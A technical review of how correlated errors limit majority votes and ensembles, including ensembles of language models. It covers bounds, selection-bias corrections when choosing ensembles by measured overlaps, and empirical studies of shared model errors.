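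The independence assumption matters more. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews how later work relaxed it. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority vote can still be more accurate than the average voter when votes are correlated, if the correlations are low enough, and that negative correlations help. Serguei Kaniovski pointed out in 2010 that the voters' accuracy and pairwise correlations do not determine the majority's accuracy, and computed the highest and lowest values they allow. Marcus Pivato proved in 2017 that large electorates can still be reliable if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the electorate grows. This can happen in a social network where people influence mainly their neighbours.

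### When members share a cause

Suppose the members share something on each question, such as training data or a misleading document. Each question has a probability q that a member answers it correctly. Given q, the members answer independently, as in Liu's model of language-model panels, but here q need not follow a Beta distribution. A member's overall accuracy is the average of q across questions.

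On a question with a given q, the share of members who are right gets closer and closer to q as the group grows. The majority of a very large group is therefore right if q is above one half and wrong if q is below it. If q is never exactly one half, the vote's error rate tends to

the probability that q is less than 1/2.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves this result and calls it a voting floor. The reviewers all skip the pages that contain 5% of the faults, so q is 0 on those faults and 0.85 on the rest. If a fault counts as found only when most reviewers report it, a large team misses 5% of the faults. That is much better than the 19.25% that one reviewer misses, but adding more reviewers can't lower it further.

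The correlation between members does not determine the floor. Consider two panels whose members are all right 75% of the time:

- In the first panel, q is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half.
- In the second panel, q is 0.8 on 90% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 10%.

The correlation between two members equals the variance of q divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall accuracy. It is 0.0225/0.1875, or 0.12, in both panels.

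| Error rate of the vote | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 19.0% | 12.3% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Second panel | 17.2% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The second panel is slightly better with 3 or 11 members and far worse with 101. Someone who tested only small groups would choose the wrong panel for a large vote, even with perfect measurements of accuracy, correlation and the vote's error rate in those groups.

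Aksu concludes that a group's reliability can grow without limit only if the group is diverse, in the sense of having conditionally independent errors. The theorem requires less. Members of the first panel are correlated, but their shared circumstances never push q below one half, so the vote still becomes as reliable as one likes. Aksu also shows that the floor is above zero for every positive correlation in the Gaussian copula model, where the shared part of the hidden score can take any value. This result depends on the shape of the model's curve as much as on the correlation.

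### The effective number of voters

A popular summary of dependence is the *effective number* of voters. If n members have accuracy p and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the share of right votes is

(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For independent members the second factor is 1. The correlated group's vote share therefore varies as much as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent members. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members count as 9.9, and no group counts as more than 1/ρ, which is ten.

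The formula matches only the variance of the vote share, as Aksu notes, so it doesn't show that the thousand members vote as accurately as ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.12, both panels have an effective number of at most 8.3. Seven independent members, each 75% accurate, would be wrong on 7.1% of questions by majority vote, and nine would be wrong on 4.9%. As the panels grow, the first panel's error rate falls well below both figures, while the second panel's stays above both.

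### A bound from accuracy and correlation

Accuracy and correlation do give a valid upper bound on the vote's error rate. Let X be the number of members who are right, with average np and variance σ². The vote is wrong when X falls short of its average by at least t = n(p − 1/2), which is positive if p is more than one half. For any positive number c, the quantity

(np − X + c)²/(t + c)²

is at least 1 whenever the vote is wrong, and it is never negative. Its average, (σ² + c²)/(t + c)², is therefore an upper bound on the vote's error rate. The bound is lowest when c = σ²/t, which gives

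majority error ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

This is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's inequality. Arrhenius and Markström attribute this bound for correlated juries to Ladha's 1992 paper. For a group of unlimited size it becomes

ρp(1 − p)/(ρp(1 − p) + (p − 1/2)²).

The table gives the bound for members with 70% accuracy. The last row shows the error rate if q follows the Beta distribution with this accuracy and correlation, as in Liu's model.

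| Correlation between members | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on the vote's error, 11 members | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Bound, 101 members | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Bound, unlimited members | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Error under the Beta model, unlimited members | 0 | 0.035 | 0.23 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the bound on an unlimited group's error rate is 0.61. One member is wrong 30% of the time, so the bound doesn't guarantee that voting is as accurate as asking one member. It is also slightly worse than the limit of twice one member's error rate, which is 0.60 and can be calculated without knowing the correlations. For a very large group, the bound is below one member's error rate only if the correlation is less than ((p − 1/2)/p)², where p is one member's accuracy. This threshold is 0.08 at 70% accuracy and 0.20 at 90%.

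A vote can be accurate even when its bound is high. Both panels with a correlation of 0.12 have a bound of 26% at unlimited size, though their true error rates are 0% and 10%. But a group's error rate can nearly reach the bound of 21% if its members are right slightly less than half of the time on 21% of questions and about 75% of the time on the others.

Arrhenius and Markström offer a different example of looseness, but it is mistaken. In their jury, exactly (n + 1)/2 of the n members are right on every case, so the majority is always right. They write that the guaranteed accuracy tends to 0 as the jury grows, but it is 100%, because the number of right votes never varies and so σ² is 0.

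### From a better bound to a better vote

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* uses this bound to argue that less correlated roles vote more accurately. Groups E and F are a counterexample that meets every condition of its proof. Going from Group F to Group E lowers the correlation from 0.29 to 0.05 and the Cantelli bound from 0.73 to 0.66, but the actual error rate doubles from 0.15 to 0.30.

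An extra assumption can make the argument valid. If q follows a Beta distribution with a fixed average of 70%, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the error rate of a very large group from 23% to 3.5%. The conclusion may therefore be right for many real groups, but that would depend on how their errors arise, which someone has to check because the inequality doesn't establish it.

The paper's experiments don't test the step either. They train a single model to reason from several roles in turn and reward it for varied text, measured by features such as word variety and sentence patterns. These measures don't show how often two roles are wrong together. For one of the models, adding this reward to otherwise similar training raised the diversity score on all six tests. Accuracy rose on four tests but fell by about 2.5 points on each of the other two, which covered ethics and common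 sense.

### Bounds from disagreement

People often measure how much members disagree, since this needs no answer key. On a question with two possible answers, two members disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If both have error rate e, then

double fault = e − (disagreement rate)/2.

So with two possible answers, the members' error rates and their disagreement rate determine the double-fault rate. With more than two, both members can be wrong and still disagree, so the equation no longer holds.

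In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for bounds that use disagreement and are tighter than the older ones. Let W be the share of members who are wrong on a case. The vote can be wrong only if W is at least 1/2, so the indicator of a wrong vote (1 if wrong, 0 if right) never exceeds 2W. Averaging over cases shows that the vote's error rate is at most twice the members' average error rate. Counting right answers gave the same limit above, and some groups reach it.

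Theisen and colleagues exclude such groups by assuming a condition they call *competence*. For every t between 0 and 1/2, W must fall between t and 1/2 at least as often as it falls between 1/2 and 1 − t. In other words, narrow wins must be at least as common as narrow losses, wherever we set the cutoff for "narrow".

Under this condition, the vote's error rate is never higher than the members' average error rate. The proof matches each lost case with a won case. If a share w of the members is wrong on the lost case, competence lets us choose a won case on which at least a share 1 − w is wrong. The two shares add up to at least 1, so the sum of the shares over all cases is at least the number of lost cases.

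The appendix of *When are ensembles really effective?* also gives limits that use disagreement. If the average error rate is e, the average disagreement rate is D and there are K possible answers, then a competent ensemble has

e − D ≤ majority error ≤ (4(K − 1)/K) × (e − D/2).

D is an average over pairs of members drawn independently, so the same member may be drawn twice. With two possible answers, the upper limit is 2e − D, half of an older bound that doesn't assume competence. If e is 20% and D is 30%, the vote is wrong at most 10% of the time. If e is still 20% but D is only 5%, the lower limit is 15%, so voting can remove at most a quarter of the average error. The lower limit doesn't assume competence either, because a vote can only correct a member who disagrees with it.

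Competence is a condition on the whole distribution of W, so pairwise figures are not enough to establish it. Theisen and colleagues checked it on test data for groups of decision trees, image classifiers and language classifiers. It held in most cases and failed slightly on two small language tasks, possibly by chance. The second panel above violates it, because 70% of the members are wrong on 10% of the questions and the panel has no matching narrow wins. Its vote still beats its members, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

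Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, replace competence with *polarization*, which is the probability that W exceeds 1/2, divided by the average of W². The average of W² is the average double fault, again for two independently drawn members, so polarization measures how many lost votes result from a given amount of double fault. It ranges from 0 to 4, and is at most 2 for competent ensembles. Kim and colleagues conjecture that it is below 4/3 for independently trained neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, and this held for all but one of the groups they tested.

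If the polarization were known, one could use it to estimate the majority vote's error from pairwise overlaps. But calculating it directly requires knowing how often most members are wrong together, which is nearly the quantity one wants to predict. In practice, one hopes to measure it on one group and reuse the value for another. Kim and colleagues found it nearly constant across different networks on the same image dataset.

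### Opinion leaders and networks

*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) studies dependence between votes that comes from an *opinion leader*, an outside influence whose view each voter copies with probability π. Otherwise the voter uses their own judgement. Karge calls a group more diverse if its voters copy less, and more able if their own judgement favours the right option by a larger margin, Δ. With two options, a margin of 0.5 means that voters who use their own judgement are right 75% of the time.

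Karge's lower bound on the vote's accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows if π is less than Δ/(1 + Δ). With two options, π is below this threshold exactly when voters are right more than half of the time even if the leader is wrong. For voters with 75% accuracy, the threshold is one third. If they copy the leader more often than that, a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is.

Karge then asks when diversity is worth more than ability. According to the resulting rule, lowering π by ε beats raising the margin by λ if

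ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(1 + Δ).

With Δ = 0.5, π = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, reducing the copying probability by about 0.053 is enough.

This rule compares guaranteed minimum accuracies and ignores both the size of the group and how often the leader is right. Suppose three people vote on two options and the leader is right 95% of the time. The abler group has 80% accuracy and copies with probability 0.2. The more diverse group has 75% accuracy and copies with probability 0.1, so it passes Karge's test easily. But the abler group's vote is right 92.0% of the time and the diverse group's only 86.5%, because copying a good leader helps. With 101 people in each group, the diverse group's vote is right more often. Almost all the remaining risk at that size comes from a wrong leader misleading the majority, which is the case Karge's rule focuses on.

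In Braha and de Aguiar's model, votes become dependent through conversation. Voters start without information and repeatedly adopt, or sometimes oppose, the view of someone they meet, while a few committed leaders never change their minds. In finite, fully mixed groups, the majority is more accurate than a random voter if that voter is right more than half the time. But conversation can make the majority less accurate than it would be if people responded only to the leaders. In simulations, networks with a few highly connected people produced stronger correlations and less accurate majority votes than ring-shaped networks, where influence stays local.

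### Committees of AI agents

For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The correct verdict was known in each case.

The votes were far from independent. For pairs of openly available models from different families, the average tetrachoric correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Repeated samples from the same model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and voting among three of them gave almost no improvement. With a tetrachoric correlation of 0.6 and 80% accuracy per member, the Gaussian model predicts that even an infinitely large committee would be wrong about 14% of the time,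 compared with 20% for one member.

Errors on good items and errors on bad items need separate correlations because they can depend on different things. Suppose five judges each approve 80% of good proposals independently. Suppose also that 20% of bad proposals fool all five judges, and that all five reject the rest. Unanimous approval then occurs for 33% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, so it is weak evidence that a proposal is good. Exactly four approvals occur only for good proposals, so a 4–1 vote is stronger evidence than a unanimous one. Li and Hai show that a milder version of this reversal can happen in their model when errors on bad items are more strongly correlated than errors on good ones.

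They estimated accuracies and correlations on half of the items and predicted committees' losses on the other half, for every number of approvals a committee could require. The loss combined wrong rejections and wrong approvals with various relative weights. Predictions that used the measured correlations explained 96.7% of the variation in loss, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence. This is good evidence that pairwise measurements can predict real votes, at least for committees of three to nine models and new items from the same benchmarks. The higher-order overlaps came from the Gaussian model, which seems to have estimated them well enough here.

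Replacing majority rule with the best threshold given how bad each kind of mistake was reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on the study's scale, even when the threshold was chosen assuming independence. Taking the correlations into account reduced the loss further, to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from no longer requiring a simple majority when one kind of mistake was worse than the other.

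### A vote that lost to its best member

The Colombian law benchmark shows how far coverage and a majority vote can differ. The majority vote of the 15 models was wrong on 48 of the 305 multiple-choice questions (84.3% accuracy), while the best model was wrong on 29. On 43 of those 48 questions, at least one model gave the right answer but was outvoted.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. A vote that is less accurate than its best member is not enough to show that the members fail together, since this can happen with an equal vote even when all members are independent. If three independent members have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time.

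The members' average accuracy is more informative. The 15 models ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged 74.6%, so the vote, at 84.3%, removed more than a third of the average model's errors. But a majority of 15 independent members with that average would be right at least 98% of the time. Most of the difference between 98% and 84.3% must come from dependence, including any caused by faulty questions.

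Correct models could seldom win the vote as a minority, because the models that were wrong on a question mostly chose the same wrong option. With four answer options, a correct minority can win if the wrong votes are spread out. For example, if six models are right and the other nine split evenly between the three wrong options, the right answer gets six votes and each wrong option gets three.

Some of the shared failures came from flaws in the questions. Of the five questions every model missed, one asked about a document the models had not received, and the benchmark's creators judged another ambiguous. They also conclude that no unsupervised method of combining the answers can recover the right ones, but they tested only a vote that counts every model equally. Giving stronger models more weight might do better than an equal vote, and using the best model alone already does.

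## What does it cost to choose an ensemble by its measured overlaps?

Reweighting models or leaving some out means choosing between ensembles. People usually choose by comparing results on a set of graded cases, and those results are only estimates. Two members that are wrong together on 8% of 1,000 test cases might be wrong together on 7% or 9% of all the cases they could be given.

If someone picks an ensemble before seeing any results, its estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low, but if they pick the one with the best results, its estimate is probably too optimistic. Suppose 38 models form 703 pairs, and every pair has a true double fault of 10%. On 1,000 cases the estimates scatter around 10%, and if they scattered independently, the lowest would be about 7%. That pair would look three points better than it is purely by chance, and on new cases its double fault would be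 about 10%. This is *selection bias*, and it gets worse as the number of candidates grows.

### Dividing the risk among the candidates

An estimate is misleading if it differs from the true value by more than some margin. Suppose there are M candidates, and the margin is wide enough that each estimate is misleading with probability at most δ/M. By the union bound, the probability that any of them is misleading is at most M × δ/M = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within the margin, including the estimate for whichever candidate someone later picks.

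The union bound holds even when the estimates are dependent. They usually are here, because they come from the same cases and many of the ensembles share members.

Statisticians call this the *Bonferroni correction*, but Olive Jean Dunn introduced it to them. In *Multiple Comparisons Among Means*, Dunn (1961) wanted confidence intervals for several comparisons between group averages. (A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time.) She divided the permitted error equally among the comparisons and used a Bonferroni inequality to show that all the intervals would then contain their true values at once with at least the intended probability. She was sure that such a simple method "must have been used before this", but she found no earlier use. She also noted that a researcher can list a very large set of comparisons in advance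 and pick from it after seeing the data, which is what someone choosing an ensemble wants to do.

### Hoeffding's margin

The width of the margin follows from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Take n independent cases, and give each a value between 0 and 1. The value could be 1 if the ensemble's vote is wrong and 0 if it is right, or it could be the share of the ensemble's pairs in which both members are wrong. The probability that the measured average differs from the true average by t or more is then at most

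2 × exp(−2nt²).

The proof works like that of the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, but it uses the average of exp(λn(measured − true − t)). For any λ > 0, this average is an upper bound on the probability that the estimate is too high by t or more. Because the cases are independent, the average is a product with one factor per case. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8 − λt). This bound is lowest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2t²), so the product of all n factors is at most exp(−2nt²). Underestimates have the same bound, and a union bound over the two directions gives the factor of 2.

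Setting 2 × exp(−2nt²) equal to δ/M and solving for t gives the margin:

t = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

The table uses n = 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05. The third row uses the number of ensembles searched in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

| Candidates | M | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One ensemble, picked in advance | 1 | 0.043 |
| All pairs of 38 models | 703 | 0.072 |
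| All five-member ensembles from 38 models | 501,942 | 0.092 |
| All ensembles of any size from 38 models | about 275 billion | 0.123 |

Searching half a million ensembles instead of one roughly doubles the margin. The margin grows this slowly because the probability of a large error falls exponentially as 2nt² rises. To make that probability M times smaller, 2nt² only has to rise by ln M, which is about 13 for half a million ensembles. Bringing the margin back to 0.043 would take about 4.6 times as many cases. The intervals in Dunn's tables also widen slowly. For large samples, her 95% intervals extend 2.24 standard errors to each side for two comparisons, 2.81 for ten and 3.48 for a hundred.

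A margin of 0.092 is still large in practice. If the ensembles' average double faults range from 5% to 15%, the margin is nearly as wide as that range. The chosen ensemble could also be worse than the best one by up to twice the margin, because its estimate may be 0.092 too low while the best ensemble's is 0.092 too high. The margin is wide partly because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a rate near one half. Low rates vary less, so methods that use exact binomial probabilities give narrower margins for them.

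### Candidates that share members

The union bound adds up the candidate ensembles' chances of having a misleading estimate, which overstates the chance that at least one estimate is misleading when several can be misleading at once. Each pair of models belongs to 7,140 of the five-member ensembles, so a pair whose measured overlap is low by chance makes all of them look better. Misleading estimates therefore often occur together, and the true chance that at least one occurs may be well below δ.

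The margin is easy to reduce for average overlaps. The average double fault of a five-member ensemble is the average of its ten pairs' double faults. If all 703 pair estimates are within 0.072 of the truth, then so are the averages for all 501,942 ensembles. We therefore only need to correct for the 703 pairs, which reduces the margin from 0.092 to 0.072.

Bax (1998), in *Validation of Voting Committees*, applies a similar idea to the error rates of votes. There are so many possible committees that testing them all directly gives no useful bounds. Bax therefore bounds the individual members' error rates and uses linear programming to work out what those bounds imply for each committee. However, the members' error rates leave a wide range for the vote's error, as in the example of three members with 60% accuracy.

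Another approach is to measure how similar the candidates are. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) studied 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. With 50,000 test images, the plain union bound guarantees, with 95% probability, that the measured accuracies of 257,397 such models are all within one percentage point of their true values. Taking the similarity into account raises that number of models about fourfold.

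Dividing 501,942 by four lowers the margin only from 0.092 to 0.088, because the margin depends on that number through its logarithm. Unless the candidates are nearly identical, the excess caution widens the margin only slightly.

### Building an ensemble after seeing the results

M has to count every ensemble that the procedure could have produced, even if nobody scored most of them. Suppose 101 models guess at random on yes-or-no questions. Someone tests them on 1,000 questions, reverses the answers of every model that scored below half, and takes a majority vote. The vote will be right about 60% of the time on those questions, though its true accuracy is 50%. Each model could have been kept or reversed, so there were 2¹⁰¹ possible ensembles. The margin for that many is 0.19, or 19 percentage points, which covers the 10-point gap between measured and true accuracy. The margin for M = 1,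 or even M = 101, would be too small to cover it.

According to Mania and colleagues, selectively combining k models after seeing their scores can produce a bias that grows like √(k/n), far larger than the √(ln k/n) for k models fixed in advance.

The simplest alternative is to split the cases, choosing an ensemble on one half and measuring it on the other. Only one ensemble is measured on the second half, so no correction is needed. With 500 cases in each half, the margin is 0.061, compared with 0.092 for the half-million ensembles on all 1,000 cases. The drawback is that the choice is based on fewer cases. With fewer than 2/δ candidates, which is 40 here, using all the cases with the correction gives a narrower margin than an equal split.

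Ignoring selection can cause serious errors. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Muthu Selva Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that measure how much a trained model reveals about its training data. An auditor gives each record a score and guesses that it was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. In several published audits, the auditors tried many thresholds and reported the best result without correcting for the selection.

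In simulations where the true leakage was known, these audits were supposed to overstate it at most 5% of the time, but did so up to 19.4% of the time. More data made this worse. In one setting, the rate rose from 1.8% with 100 samples per group to 19.4% with 10,000. The Bonferroni correction brought the rate to 0.00% in every setting, so it worked but was much more conservative than necessary. When Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed the uncorrected audits with valid methods, the reported lower bounds on leakage fell by 5% to 93%. They note that part of this drop occurs because the valid methods are themselves conservative.

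### How many members should vote?

Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, applies the correction to a smaller choice, the number of an ensemble's m members that should vote on each case. That number is odd, and the voters are drawn at random for each case.

More voters are not always better. Suppose an ensemble has five members, and on 80% of cases exactly one member is wrong, while on the other 20% three are wrong.

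| Number of voters | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate when one member is wrong | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate when three members are wrong | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| **Overall error rate** | **28%** | **14%** | **20%** |

Extra voters help on cases where most members are right and hurt on cases where most are wrong. Three voters are best here, and Bax proves that any odd number can be best for some ensemble.

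Bax estimates the error rates by counting how many members are wrong on each test case and calculating the average error rate over all possible draws of voters. These estimates never vary more than those from drawing voters and counting their wrong votes, and usually vary less, because they don't depend on which voters happen to be drawn.

An ensemble of m members (with m odd) has (m + 1)/2 possible numbers of voters. Substituting this for M gives Bax's margin, √(ln((m + 1)/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.049 with five members, 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05. If the estimates matched the table, this margin would be small enough to show that three voters beat one, but not that three beat five, because 14% and 20% are less than two margins apart. With 101 members, the margin would be 0.062.

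Bax also describes a method that first bounds the share of cases on which 0, 1, 2 or more members are wrong, then uses linear programming to find the highest and lowest error rates that fit those bounds. This method can use exact binomial bounds, which are tighter than Hoeffding's, but it has to divide δ among about twice as many bounds, so it isn't always better.

### Joint failures that never appear in the test

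Hoeffding's margin is of little use for an all-wrong rate of around 1%. The usual normal approximation is worse, because its interval has zero width when no all-wrong case appears in the test, as if joint failure were impossible.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* avoids both problems by using exact binomial probabilities. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains, it contains every rate that a binomial test would not reject, given the observed count. It is often wider than necessary, but it contains the true rate with at least the stated probability.

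The calculation is short when the count is zero. If the true rate is q, the probability of seeing no all-wrong case in N independent cases is (1 − q)^N. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%, so

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For N = 330, the number of mathematics questions that all 67 of Chen's models answered, the limit is 0.9%, compared with 6.7% from Hoeffding's one-sided inequality. The rule of three approximates the limit as 3/N. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning that zero observed events do not imply zero risk to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the formula to false alarms, reports that getting the limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without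 a failure.

Selection raises this limit too. If someone searches all 501,942 five-member ensembles for one with no all-wrong case in 330, the Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 with 0.05/501,942, and the limit rises from 0.9% to 4.8%.

Counting the cases that every member gets wrong is usually better than inferring their rate from pairs. Suppose five members are each wrong on 20% of cases, and both members of each pair are wrong on 5%. Even if these figures are exact, all five could be wrong together on anywhere from 0 to 5% of cases, and more data on pairs can't narrow that range. Finding no such case in a direct count of 330 lowers the upper limit to 0.9%, but a direct count requires every member to have answered the same cases.

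A direct count of the questions every model gets wrong can also limit what an ensemble could gain. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), the June version of the study of 67 models, takes this limit from the lower end of the interval for the all-wrong rate. The original count of 17 questions gave an interval of 3.0% to 8.1%, so no router or vote could be right more than 97% of the time. The audited count is zero, so the interval starts at zero and the ceiling is 100%.

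### Errors that a larger margin does not cover

Both Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper–Pearson interval assume independent cases. A hundred questions written from one template may amount to only a few independent ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval also assumes that the number of cases was fixed in advance, not by stopping when the count looked good.

The test cases must also resemble those the ensemble will meet in use. Suppose the ten reviewers from the earlier example are tested on typed documents, with no scanner to skip pages. Each misses 15% of the faults independently, so even a million test faults would almost certainly include none that all ten miss. On the scanned documents they review in use, all ten miss the same 5% of faults. The interval from the test would be very narrow, but it would exclude the true rate for scanned documents.

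Test sets can differ even when people try to make them alike. Mania and colleagues describe how other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark by carefully following the original procedures. Models were generally less accurate on the new images, but those that had done better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. The old results were therefore more reliable for choosing between models than for predicting their accuracy on new images.

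Grading errors can have a similar effect. The defective questions that all 67 of Chen's models appeared to fail raised every ensemble's all-wrong count by the same amount, so the ranking stayed the same but every rate was too high. Chen's original interval lies entirely above the 0.9% limit from the audited answers because the calculation allowed for chance but not for errors in the answer key.

Other grading errors affect some members more than others. An early version of Chen's grading program misread long answers, and correcting it changed the average model's accuracy by 5 percentage points and one model's by 26. An error like that can change which ensemble looks best, and grading more cases with the same program would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

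## Do ensembles chosen for diversity make fewer errors?

One way to avoid selection bias is to choose an ensemble without looking at graded answers, for example by taking models from different companies. Choosing this way reduces errors only if models that differ visibly also fail on different cases, and current language models share many of their errors. In studies of ensembles chosen for diversity, the gains were about one percentage point when the members voted, and larger when only one member had to be right.

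### How much errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One, from the company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where each question has three wrong options and random choice among them would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

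Unlike the double fault, this agreement rate doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and choose the same wrong option on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 8% and choose the same wrong option on three quarters of those. The strong pair has the higher agreement rate but gives the same wrong answer on only 6% of all questions, compared with 15% for the weak pair. Coverage depends only on whether members are wrong, but when there are several possible answers, a vote also depends on whether their wrong answers match.

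Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. On Helm, their regression predicts that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average will agree in such cases about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer adds only 2.2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds 5.0 points, a shared developer 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6.

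The best models may be becoming more alike, but the questions could also explain part of the pattern. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If 70% of the models that err on a question choose one wrong option, 20% another and 10% the third, two models that err independently will choose the same one 54% of the time. Strong models may make most of their errors on questions with one very tempting wrong option, or on questions with a mistaken answer key.

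Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since the firms had the same job description and accurate rankings would also agree. Still, the result shows that 20 separate decisions can give applicants little protection against being rejected by every firm.

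Choosing models from different families can make their errors less correlated without much reducing how often they err together. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs from 15 open models using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors on false claims was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the double fault (the rate at which both err) was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but the double fault was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

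The formula for the double fault shows why the effect is so small. If two members each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their double fault from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 17% reduces the double fault to 8.0%.

### Choosing models by how they write

Tieman and Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a kind of diversity that predicts shared errors better than family does. They collected many answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, which had nothing to do with the tests they used later. Then they measured how well pairs of answers compress together. A compression program shortens text by exploiting its patterns, so two texts with the same patterns take up little more space together than one does alone. If C is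 the compressed length, the distance between answers x and y is

(C(x and y together) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

Length and letter frequencies also affect this distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou recalculated the distance after shuffling the bytes of every answer, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance did not predict. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text.

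They compared this score with shared errors on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer. This measure therefore depends on both how often the two models fail together and how often they then agree. They corrected for chance using the other models' answers to the same question, which accounts for wrong options that many models choose.

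Pairs of models with more diverse writing shared fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. This is a partial rank correlation that holds fixed the pair's average accuracy, the gap between their accuracies and the difference in meaning between their answers. Its square is about 0.05, so the writing-diversity score accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in ranks. The correlation was weaker with other tools. It was −0.106 with a different measure of meaning and −0.070 with the compression program gzip, where the interval included zero. A version of the score that removes each model's typical level gave steadier results, between −0.19 and −0.34 in every combination tested. Difference in meaning had almost no association with shared errors when only accuracy was held fixed (−0.019).

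Tieman and Markou then ranked all 501,942 five-member ensembles by the diversity of their writing. They compared the top 200 with ensembles whose members had similar accuracy. An answer needed three of the five votes to win.

| Majority vote, per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 most diverse ensembles | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Ensembles of similar accuracy | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

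The diverse ensembles gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers overall, and fewer on every benchmark. The largest drop, 4.3 per 100 questions, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. The diverse ensembles also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there, because they more often failed to reach a majority. Without that test, the average reduction was 0.9 per 100, still about a tenth. In a related comparison on nine benchmarks, all five members were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100, which slightly raises Chen's ceiling on what a vote can gain.

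This choice needs no correction for searching half a million ensembles, because the search used no graded answers. But the votes came from the same models and benchmarks as the correlations, so they are not an independent test of the measure.

### Better than which member?

A vote can improve on similar ensembles and still be less accurate than the best member. In the 200 diverse ensembles, the average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, the majority vote 72.4% and the most common answer 78.1%. Tieman and Markou identified the best member on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, where it answered 84.7% correctly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reported the same order of accuracy for its 15 models.

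*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* compared each ensemble with its best member. It examined every possible trio from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, from 22 on TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions) and from 20 on MuSiQue (whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs). A majority vote beat the best member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 0.61% on MuSiQue.

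Every trio had questions that its best member got wrong and another member got right. A vote corrects the best member's wrong answer only if both of the others are right, and overrules its right answer if both are wrong. The vote overruled right answers about three to four times as often as it corrected wrong ones. Choosing the best member on half of the questions and testing on the other half made the comparison fairer to the vote, which then beat the best member in 16%, 13% and 3% of trios.

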